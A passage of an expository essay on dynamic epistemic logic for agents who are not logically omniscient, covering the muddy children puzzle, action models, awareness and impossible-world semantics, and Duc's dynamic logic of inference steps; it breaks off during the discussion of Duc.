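# Dynamic epistemic logic for agents who are not logically omniscient: how bounded reasoners reason about each other's beliefs

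## What does dynamic epistemic logic assume about its agents?

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Jaakko Hintikka gave it its modern form in a 1962 book that treated "a knows that" as a logical operator alongside "not" and "and". Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a family of logics that began with a 1989 paper by Jan Plaza, adds events, such as an announcement, a peek at a card or a private message. It describes what each agent knows after an event, including what each knows about the others' knowledge. Computer scientists apply DEL to processes that exchange messages, and philosophers apply it to puzzles about knowledge such as the surprise examination.

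In standard DEL, agents know everything that follows logically from what they know, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Each agent also treats the others as logically omniscient. This second assumption follows from how DEL represents knowledge rather than being stated as an axiom, so that representation needs explaining first.

### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things might be. An agent who lacks information cannot tell which of several worlds is the actual one, and she knows exactly those things that are true in every world she cannot rule out. A model M = (W, R, V) puts this into symbols. W is a set of worlds. R gives each agent a an accessibility relation R_a, where w R_a v means that at world w agent a considers v possible. V gives each atom, a basic statement such as "a is muddy", the set of worlds where it is true. Writing M, w ⊨ φ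 for "φ is true at world w of M", the truth clauses are:

- M, w ⊨ p if and only if w is in V(p), for an atom p;
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at w;
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at w;
- M, w ⊨ K_a φ ("a knows φ") if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every v with w R_a v.

The belief operator B_a has the same clause as K_a but uses a different relation. For knowledge, logicians usually take R_a to be an equivalence relation, so that agent a cannot tell linked worlds apart. The actual world is then always among those she considers possible, so what she knows is true. This gives the logic S5. For belief, they require only that she consider at least one world possible and have full access to her own beliefs. This gives KD45, in which beliefs can be false but cannot contradict each other.

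The clause for knowledge also covers higher-order knowledge (knowledge about someone's knowledge), since φ may itself contain K_b. K_a K_b φ is true at w if φ holds at every world reachable from w by following an a-arrow and then a b-arrow. One model thus represents what each agent knows about the facts and about the other agents' knowledge, at every level, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls remarkable.

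### Public announcements and the muddy children

The simplest event is a public announcement, which tells all agents a truth at once. The formula [ψ]φ means "after the announcement of ψ, φ is true", and its clause sends the reader to a new model:

M, w ⊨ [ψ]φ if and only if M, w ⊨ ψ implies M|ψ, w ⊨ φ.

Here M|ψ is the model M without the worlds where ψ is false and the arrows to and from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) notes, this presupposes that the announcement is true and that every agent accepts it without question. Van Ditmarsch (2025) illustrates the effect with two formulas. The formula p → K_a p is not valid, since agents do not know every truth, whereas [p]K_a p is valid, since a knows p once it has been publicly announced. An announcement can also make itself false. "It is raining and a does not know it" may be true when a hears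 it, but it is false afterwards because a then knows that it is raining.

The standard test case is the muddy children puzzle. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) tentatively traces it to a parlour game with blackened noses, described in a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. Some children come in from play. Each can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, and repeats the request until somebody does. Suppose there are three children, a, b and c, all muddy.

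A string of three digits can stand for each world, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, in the order a, b, c. There are eight, and they form the corners of a cube. Child a cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in the first digit, and b and c are in the same position with the second and third. The father announces m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, which deletes 000. Then he makes his request and nobody moves. The model treats this silence as a public announcement that no child knows whether she is muddy:

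¬(K_a m_a ∨ K_a ¬m_a) ∧ ¬(K_b m_b ∨ K_b ¬m_b) ∧ ¬(K_c m_c ∨ K_c ¬m_c).

At 100, child a knows that she is muddy, because she sees two clean faces and 000 has already been deleted. Likewise, b knows at 010 and c knows at 001. The silence means that no child knows, so it deletes all three worlds. Before the silence, a could not tell 110 from 010. Now that 010 is gone, she knows at 110 that she is muddy, and b knows that she is too. By the same reasoning, two children know at 101 and two at 011. 111 is now the only world where nobody knows, so a second silence deletes all the others.

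| Event | Worlds left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 8 |
| The father speaks | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 7 |
| First silence | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 4 |
| Second silence | 111 | 1 |

At the third request all three step forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that if only two children are muddy, those two step forward at the second request, and their movement deletes 111 instead. In general, m muddy children step forward at the mth request, regardless of how many children are clean. Van Ditmarsch proves this by induction. A muddy child who sees m − 1 muddy faces is unsure whether the total is m − 1 or m. If it were m − 1, those children would have stepped forward one request earlier. Since they did not, she must be muddy too.

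It may seem odd that the father's remark matters, since each child already sees two muddy faces. Without it, though, the silences carry no information. In the full cube every child is uncertain about herself at every world, so "nobody knows" is true everywhere and deletes nothing, however often the father asks. What the remark changes lies several levels up. At 111, before he speaks, a cannot rule out 011; at 011, b cannot rule out 001; and at 001, c cannot rule out 000. So everyone knows that somebody is muddy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but a considers it possible that b considers it possible that c considers it possible that nobody is. Afterwards it is common knowledge that somebody is muddy: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. (Three children can manage with less: Kline (2012), in *Evaluations of Epistemic Components for Resolving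 the Muddy Children Puzzle*, gives a solution without common knowledge, in a logic that limits the depth of nested beliefs.)

The solution also depends on how well the children reason. The first silence deletes 100 because a would have stepped forward there. This holds only if a would have drawn the conclusion in time, and the others can learn from the silence only if they rely on her having done so. The formula for silence, "nobody knows", does not allow for a child who has all the information she needs but is still thinking. The version of the puzzle that van Ditmarsch quotes covers this with the remark that "the children are, obviously, perfect logicians".

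### Action models

Most messages do not reach everybody. To deal with the others, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki proposed in 1998 to describe an event in the same way as a state of knowledge, by a set of alternatives with arrows between them. An action model A = (E, Q, pre) consists of a set E of events, a relation Q_a for each agent, where e Q_a f means that when e takes place a thinks f may be taking place, and a precondition pre(e) for each event, a formula that must be true for e to happen. The product update combines a model M with an action model A into a new model M ⊗ A:

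- its worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that M, w ⊨ pre(e);
- agent a considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) if and only if w R_a v and e Q_a f;
- an atom is true at (w, e) if and only if it was true at w.

The updated model pairs each world with every event that could have happened there. An agent is unsure between two pairs exactly when she was unsure between their worlds and is also unsure between their events. Each pair keeps the facts of its world. The formula [A, e]φ is true at w if pre(e) is false at w or φ is true at (w, e) in the updated model.

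The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a secret message. Neither a nor b knows whether p, which is true at world w and false at world v. Then a alone learns p, and b does not suspect that anything has happened. The action model has an event e with precondition p and an event f with a precondition that every world satisfies. When e occurs, a considers only e possible and b considers only f possible. The updated model has three worlds, (w, e), (w, f) and (v, f). At the actual world, (w, e), a's only arrow leads back to the same world, so she knows p. b's arrows lead to (w, f) and (v, f), where everything is as it was before, so b falsely believes that a still does not know whether p. A public announcement of ψ is the special case with a single event, whose precondition is ψ.

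### What omniscience consists of

"Logical omniscience" covers several principles, which are worth separating because the remedies for it often remove some and keep others. In the list of principles below, a formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model.

| Principle | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Closure under known implication | (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ is valid |
| Closure under valid implication | if φ → ψ is valid, so is K_a φ → K_a ψ |
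| Closure under equivalence | if φ ↔ ψ is valid, so is K_a φ ↔ K_a ψ |
| Knowledge of all logical truths | if φ is valid, so is K_a φ |

The first principle is the distribution axiom and the last is the necessitation rule. Both belong to the minimal modal logic on which DEL builds, as van Ditmarsch (2020) sets it out in *To Be Announced*. Together they imply the second principle, which implies the third. The converse fails, because an agent who treats equivalent statements alike but never puts two pieces of knowledge together satisfies the third principle without the first.

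All four follow directly from the clause for K_a. If φ and φ → ψ are true at every world that a considers possible, then so is ψ, because the laws of logic hold at each world. A valid formula is true at every world, including all those that a considers possible. The agent never does any reasoning. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) gives an example of the problem this causes. Someone knows the axioms of arithmetic but not a theorem that nobody has yet proved. To represent her ignorance, the model needs a world where the axioms hold and the theorem fails, but no such world is consistent.

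Standard DEL for knowledge adds unlimited introspection through two axioms: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ (if an agent knows something, she knows that she knows it) and ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ (if she doesn't know it, she knows that she doesn't). The first axiom applies again to its own result, so an agent who knows φ also knows that she knows that she knows it, and so on to any depth. This further idealisation depends on the shape of the accessibility relation, so a logician who doubts it can choose a relation with a different shape. The four closure principles, however, hold for every accessibility relation. Avoiding them requires changing either the worlds, for example by adding impossible worlds where logical laws can fail, or the clause for knowledge, for example by adding an awareness filter.

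Events bring no relief either. For public announcements the following equivalence is valid:

[ψ]K_a φ ↔ (ψ → K_a[ψ]φ).

After someone announces ψ, agent a knows φ if and only if, supposing ψ is true, she already knew that φ would hold after the announcement. She draws every conclusion she can from the news as soon as she hears it. In the muddy children puzzle, the children don't use the time between the father's requests to think, because they have finished thinking before he repeats himself.

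### Why each agent takes the others to be omniscient

As van Ditmarsch notes, the basic logic has no axioms about the interaction between agents. Yet the assumption of logical omniscience still extends to what agents know about each other. If φ implies ψ by logic, then two uses each of necessitation and distribution show that any agent who knows that another agent knows φ also knows that the other agent knows ψ.

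1. φ → ψ (valid, by assumption)
2. K_b(φ → ψ) (necessitation for b)
3. K_b φ → K_b ψ (distribution for b)
4. K_a(K_b φ → K_b ψ) (necessitation for a)
5. K_a K_b φ → K_a K_b ψ (distribution for a)

The last line means that if a knows that b knows φ, then a knows that b knows ψ. Suppose φ is "at least one of us is muddy, and a and c are clean" and ψ is "b is muddy". Anyone would expect b to make that inference. But the derivation also works when the shortest proof of ψ from φ is millions of pages long, and a then credits b with having found it.

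Line 4 is the stronger claim. It holds whether or not b knows φ, so a is certain in advance that b's knowledge is closed under this implication and every other valid one. The same reasoning extends to more agents. Line 5 is also a valid implication, so necessitation and distribution for a third agent c give K_c K_a K_b φ → K_c K_a K_b ψ, and repeating the step puts any string of agents in front. In versions of DEL with an operator for common knowledge, a single rule covers all these cases by making every valid formula common knowledge. Since line 3 is valid, it is common knowledge that b is logically omniscient. For the same reason, it is common knowledge that every agent has whatever powers of introspection the logic grants.

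In these models, what agent a knows about b's knowledge depends on the worlds a considers possible. The usual clause for knowledge determines what b knows at each world, so there is no world in which b has missed a consequence of what b knows.

Replacing knowledge with belief does not avoid this result, even though beliefs can be false, because distribution and necessitation also hold for B_a and the derivation goes through unchanged. In the secret message example, b is wrong about what a has learned. A KD45 agent can be wrong about the facts, about what others have heard, and about what they believe as a result. But she cannot believe, or even consider it possible, that someone has failed to see a consequence of his own beliefs.

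### Common knowledge of the model

DEL also assumes, though its formulas do not state it, that agents know the model that describes them, because they need it to work out what the others believe. Take the muddy children again at 111. Child a sees that b and c are muddy, so she considers only 111 and 011 possible. She is certain that 001 is not the actual world, but she needs it to work out what b would think if she herself were clean, and she needs 000 to work out what b would then think c believes. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, call worlds like 111 and 011 actually possible for a, and worlds like 001 and 000 virtually possible. Following Artemov, they argue that agents can compute each other's higher-order beliefs only if both sets of worlds, with all the arrows, are common knowledge. If a were unsure which worlds b's arrows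 lead to, she could not work out what b believes, and if b were unsure whether a knew this, he could not work out what a believes about him.

Artemov makes part of this precise. He begins with a set of worlds, each a complete and consistent list of formulas that already includes formulas about knowledge. He then says that an agent a considers v possible at w if everything she knows at w is true at v. By this definition, what she knows is true at every world she considers possible, but a formula can be true at all those worlds without her knowing it. The smallest example is a single world whose list contains both p and ¬Kp. The standard clause for K rules this out, because p is true at every world she considers possible. She would know p if she had the model in front of her, since she could check each of those worlds. Under the standard clause, then, she knows whatever she could read off from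 the model.

Artemov informally describes the standard models as "models commonly known to all agents". He also proves that the collection of all worlds compatible with a set of assumptions Γ is a standard model if and only if Γ implies its own common knowledge. Many ordinary descriptions of a situation do not meet this condition. For example, "agent 1 knows m" does not imply that agent 2 knows m, let alone that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows it.

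Giving up common knowledge of the model would not by itself get rid of omniscience. Artemov's worlds still obey S5, so at each of them the agent knows every theorem of S5 and her knowledge is closed under known implication. She therefore knows every tautology, however long, though she can be ignorant of the theorem of arithmetic because propositional logic alone does not derive it from the axioms.

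The action model raises the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a strength of DEL that a description of an event is independent of what the agents knew before. For example, the same action model for "Ann may have peeked at Bob's card" gives the right result whether or not Ann has already told Bob the colour of her own card. Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017) disagree, and *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions* gives a good counterexample. Anne and Bob do not know whether a policy has passed. Carl tells them both in French, which Bob understands and Anne does not. The obvious action model has two events, "Carl says it passed" and "Carl says it failed", which Bob can tell apart and Anne cannot. After the update, Bob knows whether the policy passed and Anne does not, which is right. But Anne also knows that Bob knows, and Bob knows that she does not, although nothing in the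 story tells either of them what languages the other speaks. This happens because the action model specifies who can distinguish which events, and so makes that common knowledge.

The modeller can repair this by adding worlds where Bob speaks no French and a third event in which Carl talks and Bob does not understand. Anne is then unsure whether Bob has learned anything. If the story changes so that Anne speaks French too, the third event no longer fits, because Anne now learns the news whether Bob does or not, and the modeller has to split that event in two. Nalls and Bjorndahl object that the modeller must work out what the agents should be unsure about and write it into the action model each time, when the logic was supposed to do that for her.

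The repair is clumsy, but it works because there are possible worlds where Bob speaks no French. The modeller cannot represent a doubt about Bob's reasoning in the same way. She would need a world where Bob knows φ but does not know some ψ that follows from it, and the clause for K_b rules out such a world in every model, however many worlds and events she adds.

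## Why give up the perfect reasoner, and why is a weaker logic not enough?

A modeller who wants worlds where Bob misses a consequence of what he knows must change the standard models. But she may decide she doesn't need such worlds if she thinks epistemic logic was never meant to describe people as they are. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, Solaki (2021) sets out the main arguments for keeping the ideal reasoner and rejects them. These arguments rest on different premises and need separate answers.

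### A harmless idealisation?

One defence of epistemic logic, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker discussed in 1991, compares the perfect reasoner to the frictionless plane, an accepted idealization in physics. Its three premises are that limits of time and memory affect reasoning as friction affects a sliding block, that reasoning would reach perfect consistency and closure without those limits, and that the gap between real reasoners and the ideal is small enough to ignore, at least in a first model.

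Evidence on deduction counts against the last two premises. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In the early versions, fewer than 10% got it right, and most chose A and 4 or A alone. Yet the task needs only two rules of inference: modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and modus tollens (from φ → ψ and ¬ψ, infer ¬φ). People find modus tollens much harder. In a 1979 experiment by Marcus and Rips that Solaki cites, participants accepted modus ponens 98% of the time and modus tollens 52% of the time, and took about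 a second longer to accept modus tollens.

Defenders can answer that people possess both rules but sometimes slip, as a fluent speaker sometimes garbles a sentence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained errors on the selection task this way, since people do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Solaki replies that slips would be random, but people who fail one reasoning task also tend to fail others.

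Some participants may also understand a task differently from the experimenter, and this suggestion is harder to dismiss. In the suppression task, participants learn that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. They conclude that she will be there. Many withdraw the conclusion when they also learn that she will study late there if the library stays open. That is sensible if they take the extra premise as a hint that the library may be shut. The experiments therefore don't show which rules people follow, but they also don't support the idea that people's beliefs are closed, or nearly closed, under classical logic.

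The comparison with physics fails in another way. Solaki objects that physicists who learn how to include friction prefer the new model, whereas defenders of the standard logic treat that logic as already good enough. She accepts simplification as a starting point.

### A norm?

Other defenders hold that the logic describes how agents ought to reason, so the fact that people miss consequences of their beliefs does not refute it. This defence assumes that an agent ought to believe everything that follows from what she believes, which is doubtful. If she knows p, she ought also to know p ∧ p, p ∧ p ∧ p and so on, but it is hard to see why she should spend any time on these. On this view she ought also to keep all her beliefs consistent, which Christopher Cherniak argued even an imaginary supercomputer could not do with only 138 beliefs.

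Solaki appeals to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. For example, a professor who has taught the axioms of arithmetic cannot fairly fail her students for not deriving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) in the exam.

This does not make whatever people do correct, because ability only sets an upper limit on what a norm can demand. The same professor can still mark a student down for failing a textbook exercise. Solaki's standard forbids believing both p and ¬p, but it is less strict about a set such as {p → q, ¬q, p ∨ r, ¬r ∨ q}, whose inconsistency takes several steps to uncover (¬q gives ¬p, which gives r, which gives q).

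The string of conjunctions also counts against the weaker claim that closure is an ideal to approach, so that believing more of the consequences is always better. An agent who derives p ∧ p ∧ p comes closer to closure but wastes her time. Hintikka did not defend his logic as a norm.

### A theory of implicit information?

Hintikka made a different suggestion in his 1962 book, that people know the consequences of their knowledge "virtually" but not "actively". The computer scientist Hector Levesque later made a similar distinction between explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, and implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Standard epistemic logic is correct by definition as a theory of implicit belief.

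Virtual knowledge is a useful notion, so the philosopher Max Hocutt's complaint that it looks tailor-made to fit the logic seems too harsh. Rasmussen (2015) points out in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that it is the right notion for asking what information an agent has stored, or what the world must be like given what she knows. But an agent acts and answers questions using her explicit knowledge, which the logic no longer describes if we read it as being about virtual knowledge.

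None of these defences helps an agent who has to predict someone else. Suppose that in the muddy children puzzle only b is muddy. Once the father has spoken, b has enough information to step forward at the first request, but she is too slow to do so. Child a sees mud on b and none on c. If a assumes that b is a perfect reasoner, she infers that b must have seen another muddy face. Since c is clean, a concludes that the face is her own and steps forward at the second request, although she is clean too. It doesn't help a that b ought to have worked out the answer, or that b knew it implicitly. Child a is probably not a perfect reasoner either, since adults in the experiments that Solaki reviews often misjudge what another person knows.

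### Three ways to let b miss a conclusion

The slow child also lets us compare logicians' models of agents who miss conclusions. At 010, where only b is muddy, her father has told her m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, and she can see that ¬m_a and ¬m_c. Let F be the set of these three formulas, which together imply m_b. After the announcement, 010 is the only world that b considers possible, so by the standard clause she knows m_b. In each of the models below, however, she knows only the formulas in F.

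Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed an awareness filter. Each world w comes with a set A_b(w) of formulas, and b explicitly knows φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world she considers possible and φ is in A_b(w). The model keeps its single world, with A_b(010) = F. Since m_b is true there but lies outside the set, b knows it only implicitly. The set can contain the formulas that b has worked out so far. She need not lack the idea of having mud on her forehead, although the word "awareness" suggests that she does.

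Hintikka in 1975 and Veikko Rantala in 1982 used impossible worlds, where a list determines which formulas are true instead of the usual truth clauses. In the model for b, she considers two worlds possible, 010 and an impossible world x whose list is F. As before, she knows φ if φ is true at every world she considers possible. The formulas in F are true at both worlds, so she knows them. She does not know m_b, because it is missing from the list and so is not true at x. (¬m_b is missing too, so x is incomplete but contains no contradiction. Other impossible worlds may contain both p and ¬p.) Validity still depends only on the possible worlds, so the facts still obey classical logic, but b's knowledge need not be closed under it.

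The crudest way to avoid logical omniscience is to stop defining knowledge by what is true across possible worlds. A syntactic, or sentential, model instead gives each world w a list C_b(w) of sentences, and b knows φ at w if and only if φ is on that list. The model for b consists of the single world 010, with C_b(010) = F.

If the sets and lists can contain any formulas, all four closure principles of the standard logic fail in all three approaches. For example, an agent who knows only the formulas in {p, p → q} does not know q, so closure under known implication fails. She also does not know p ∨ q, which follows logically from p; p ∧ p, which is equivalent to p; or the logical truth q ∨ ¬q. Introspection fails too, because the set contains no formula about her own knowledge. However, modellers usually want the sets to have some structure, and the restrictions they impose restore some closure.

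| Restriction | Closure that returns | Closure that still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness sets include every subformula of their members | Known implication; the step from φ ∧ ψ to φ and to ψ | Valid implication, equivalence, logical truths |
| Awareness sets include exactly the formulas built from certain atoms | Known implication; the other three principles for formulas built from those atoms | The other three principles when further atoms come in |
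| Impossible worlds obey a weaker logic | Everything that follows in the weaker logic | Classical inferences that the weaker logic lacks |
| Lists are closed under chosen rules of inference | Everything those rules derive, in any number of steps | Everything they cannot derive |

Rasmussen notes that the restriction to subformulas fully restores closure under known implication. If b knows φ and φ → ψ, then ψ is true at every world she considers possible, as in the standard models. She is also aware of ψ, because it is a subformula of φ → ψ, so she knows ψ.

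### What each approach can express

The three models for b resemble each other closely for a reason. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares these approaches and a fourth, algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows φ if an algorithm she runs answers "Yes" to φ. It starts from a known theorem that, for any finite set F of formulas and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the formulas in F. The proof uses models as small as those above. It follows that no axiom about knowledge is valid in any of the four approaches, which leaves only propositional logic.

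The theorem depends, though, on an awareness model in which the agent considers no world possible. Every formula is then true at all the worlds she considers possible, so the awareness filter alone determines what she explicitly believes. If she must consider at least one possible world, as the logic KD45 requires, then everything she explicitly believes is true there, and she can no longer believe both p and ¬p. An agent who considers only impossible worlds can still believe both. A subtler difference remains even when agents of both kinds must consider some possible world. With impossible worlds, an agent who knows that she knows φ also knows φ, whereas an awareness filter can let through "I know φ" and keep out φ.

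Awareness and impossible worlds differ more once probability is added. Halpern and Pucella distribute probability over the worlds that an agent considers possible and let the probability of φ be the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. An awareness filter doesn't change this sum, so equivalent formulas always receive the same probability. With impossible worlds, they can receive different probabilities, and the usual rules of probability can fail. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to a possible world where p is true and 1/2 to an impossible world that contains both p and ¬p. Then p has probability 1 and ¬p has probability 1/2, which add up to more than 1. Allowing equivalent formulas to differ in probability matters for describing people, who respond differently to an operation when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die.

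Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing among the approaches by asking why the agent falls short of omniscience. If she lacks a concept, an awareness set is natural and easy to build from the atomic propositions she does understand. If she follows a known procedure, algorithmic knowledge fits better. Their example of such an agent is the standard attacker in security protocol analysis, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he holds but cannot break a code.

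Sometimes one agent doesn't know what procedure another is using. For example, Alice may wonder whether the eavesdropper Eve has decrypted a message but have no idea what method Eve is using. Standard DEL rules out this doubt about Eve's success, but an awareness model can include some worlds where Eve is aware of the content and others where she is not, and Alice can assign a probability to each group.

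Impossible worlds suit an agent whose picture of the situation is faulty. Alice, for example, does not know whether a large number n is prime. She considers two alternatives, one of which is impossible because arithmetic settles whether n is prime. A model with impossible worlds includes both alternatives, so it describes the situation as she sees it. An awareness model can reproduce her ignorance with only the true alternative and a filter that blocks the answer, but it then describes her from the standpoint of someone who already knows the answer.

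### Are impossible worlds only lists?

Critics object that impossible worlds explain nothing, because an impossible world can contain any formulas and so a modeller can produce any pattern of knowledge. Solaki reports versions of this objection from Timothy Williamson, for whom anything goes in such models, and from Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, who observe that the unrestricted approach reduces to listing an agent's beliefs. The model for child b supports their objection. World x is the list F under another name, and the model's only explanation for her not knowing m_b is that x lacks it.

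The objection has less force against models with several impossible worlds, because representing Alice's uncertainty about n, or her probability that it is prime, requires alternatives that a list of the sentences she knows does not supply. Halpern and Pucella also suggest how an agent might arrive at these worlds. She describes a situation by a few conditions without checking that they are consistent, then applies a quick test that discards the plainly impossible worlds. If she wonders which of k numbers are prime, she starts with 2^k worlds, one for each combination of answers, although only one combination is possible. A quick test might show that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more time, she can apply a stricter test and discard more worlds.

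Their second example is a rule book that allows female students to play sports and forbids female faculty from playing. A reader who has not noticed the conflict may consider a world where one woman is both student and faculty, and so is both allowed and forbidden to play. In this example, the impossible world arises because the reader combined the rules without comparing them.

Solaki replies more generally that the right impossible worlds are hard to select because it is hard to say what a limited but competent agent should believe, and that other repairs of the standard semantics face the same difficulty. This is fair, since an awareness set needs as much justification as an impossible world. But the reply doesn't explain why b has reasoned as far as F and no further. To explain that, Solaki adds explicit steps of inference to her models, each of which takes effort.

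### Implication is not the only problem

Recent work on ignorance shows that removing closure under implication is a poor test of a repair. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, restate omniscience as the claim that an agent who is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of any of its consequences. They distinguish three kinds of ignorance: not knowing whether φ, not knowing φ although it is true, and disbelieving φ although it is true. For each kind they examine closure under implication, closure under equivalence, and the principle that nobody is ignorant of a logical truth.

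Closure under implication fails for all three kinds in ordinary possible-worlds models, where every agent is a perfect reasoner. Someone who knows that it is not raining is not ignorant whether it is raining and cold, because she knows that it isn't. "It is raining and cold" implies "it is cold", yet she may be ignorant whether it is cold, even though her reasoning is sound. Closure under equivalence, however, holds for all three kinds, so an agent who is not ignorant of one formula is not ignorant of any logically equivalent one, however hard the equivalence is to see. The principle about logical truths holds for the first two kinds. It fails for disbelief only because of an oddity in the definition, by which an agent who considers no world possible except the actual one disbelieves every truth.

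To remove the remaining principles, Kubyshkina and Petrolo assign each formula a topic, which combines the topics of its atoms, and let an agent grasp only some topics. They adapt Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who knew that England could avoid war with France (p) but had no concept of nuclear war. The formula p is equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), where q is about nuclear war, but William is ignorant of the second formula because he does not grasp its topic. All three principles now fail for all three kinds of ignorance.

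For the first two kinds, however, the gain is limited to topics the agent does not grasp. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's systems, an agent who grasps the topic of a logical truth is not ignorant of it, however long it is. William can miss a short tautology about nuclear weapons but not a million-page tautology about ordinary war. The filter represents a missing concept, so it does not capture the problem of child b, who is short of time.

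### The dilemma of omniscience and incompetence

An agent with limited reasoning ability can still draw simple inferences. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, call an agent logically competent if she does not miss the trivial consequences of what she believes. A consequence is trivial for an agent if she can derive it in at most n applications of rules from a set R. Both n and R depend on the agent, because more consequences are trivial for a trained logician than for a beginner. Models that don't close beliefs under any rules do not guarantee logical competence. In such a model, an agent may believe that it is raining and that the streets are wet if it is raining, but have no opinion about whether the streets are wet.

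The obvious remedy is to close impossible worlds, awareness sets or lists under trivial consequence only. Let n be 1, and let R contain a single rule: from a disjunction and the negation of one of its members, infer the rest of the disjunction. Suppose the impossible world x contains the formulas in F and is closed under one step of this rule.

1. x contains m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c and ¬m_a, so it must also contain m_b ∨ m_c.
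2. x now contains m_b ∨ m_c and ¬m_c, so it must also contain m_b.

Child b therefore knows m_b, the conclusion the model allowed her to miss. The argument takes two steps here. If there are a hundred children and b is the only muddy one, it takes 99, and she still reaches the conclusion at once. Any proof is a chain of single steps, so if R contains enough rules to derive every classical consequence, closure under one step makes her omniscient.

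Rasmussen gives the argument in reverse. If a world contains the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion, then any proof of the conclusion from those premises has a first line that the world lacks. That line follows by one easy step from lines the world contains, so the world is not closed under easy steps.

Jens Christian Bjerring published this impossibility result in 2013, showing that a world closed under trivial consequence is closed under full consequence. The result does not depend on impossible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper show that no agent can believe the premises of a derivation, believe every trivial consequence of her beliefs, and fail to believe the conclusion. Closing only the original beliefs under one step, and not the beliefs that result, does not avoid the problem. Agent b would then believe m_b ∨ m_c and ¬m_c without believing m_b, which is a trivial consequence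 of those beliefs.

Changing the logic does not help either. Levesque and others give φ and ¬φ separate truth values, so both or neither can be true at a world. If φ and ¬φ are both true at a world and ψ is not, ¬φ ∨ ψ is still true there, so closure under known implication fails. But the agent still knows everything that follows from her knowledge in the new logic. If she knows φ and ψ, for example, she knows every conjunction that repeats them, however long. Her errors are also of the wrong kind. In Levesque's logic, b can fail to infer m_b from m_b ∨ m_c and ¬m_c because the inference is invalid, so she cannot make it however long she thinks. Bjerring and Skipper make a similar point about a computer program that searches for proofs using classical rules and falls short of omniscience because its resources run out.

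Rasmussen traces the dilemma to static models, which describe what an agent knows at the end of her reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Bjerring and Skipper's test of competence supports this diagnosis. Someone who answers "yes" as soon as she hears a question need not have believed the answer beforehand, since the question may have prompted her to infer it. They therefore treat competence as an ability to move from one belief state to another that also contains the conclusion. The chain argument does not undermine this ability, because b can take the step to m_b ∨ m_c and stop there.

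## How can drawing a conclusion be modelled as a step that takes effort?

Child b has three premises, m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, ¬m_a and ¬m_c. She needs two inferences to reach m_b, and she may make only one or neither. Standard DEL has operators for events such as announcements but none for thinking, so several logicians have added inference as another kind of event.

### Thinking hard enough

Duc argued in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997) that the usual closure axioms have the wrong form. They should state that an agent who knows the premises of a valid rule will know the conclusion if the agent "thinks hard enough". His reason is that knowing a law of logic, such as modus ponens, means being able to use it, rather than keeping a fact about the world in memory.

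Duc first gives each rule its own action. If ⟨MP⟩χ means "χ is true after some use of modus ponens", then closure under known implication becomes:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → ⟨MP⟩Kψ.

A longer argument is a sequence of actions. In the standard logic, someone who knows φ ∧ (φ → ψ) also knows φ ∧ ψ, but in Duc's version she knows this after she has split the conjunction, used modus ponens and joined φ to ψ.

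The last of these steps works only if she still remembers φ. Duc therefore adds a persistence axiom, Kφ → [R]Kφ, which means that she still knows φ after any use of rule R. He restricts it to formulas that thinking cannot make false. This excludes "I do not know ψ", which may be true before an inference and false afterwards. He also accepts a step from Kφ to KKφ but rejects one from ¬Kφ to K¬Kφ, because the agent may come to know φ while she is thinking.

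Naming every rule makes the formulas long, and the choice of rules is partly arbitrary because many sets of rules yield the same logic. Duc's final system replaces the separate actions with a single operator. ⟨F⟩φ means "φ is true after some course of thought", where a course of thought is any finite sequence of one or more basic inferences. (F stands for "future", and the operator obeys the axioms of a simple logic of time.) All four closure principles of the standard logic fail in this system, and even K(φ ∧ ψ) → Kφ is not a theorem. Two weaker principles replace distribution and necessitation:

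- (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → ⟨F⟩Kψ is a theorem;
- if φ is a theorem of propositional logic, then ⟨F⟩Kφ is a theorem.

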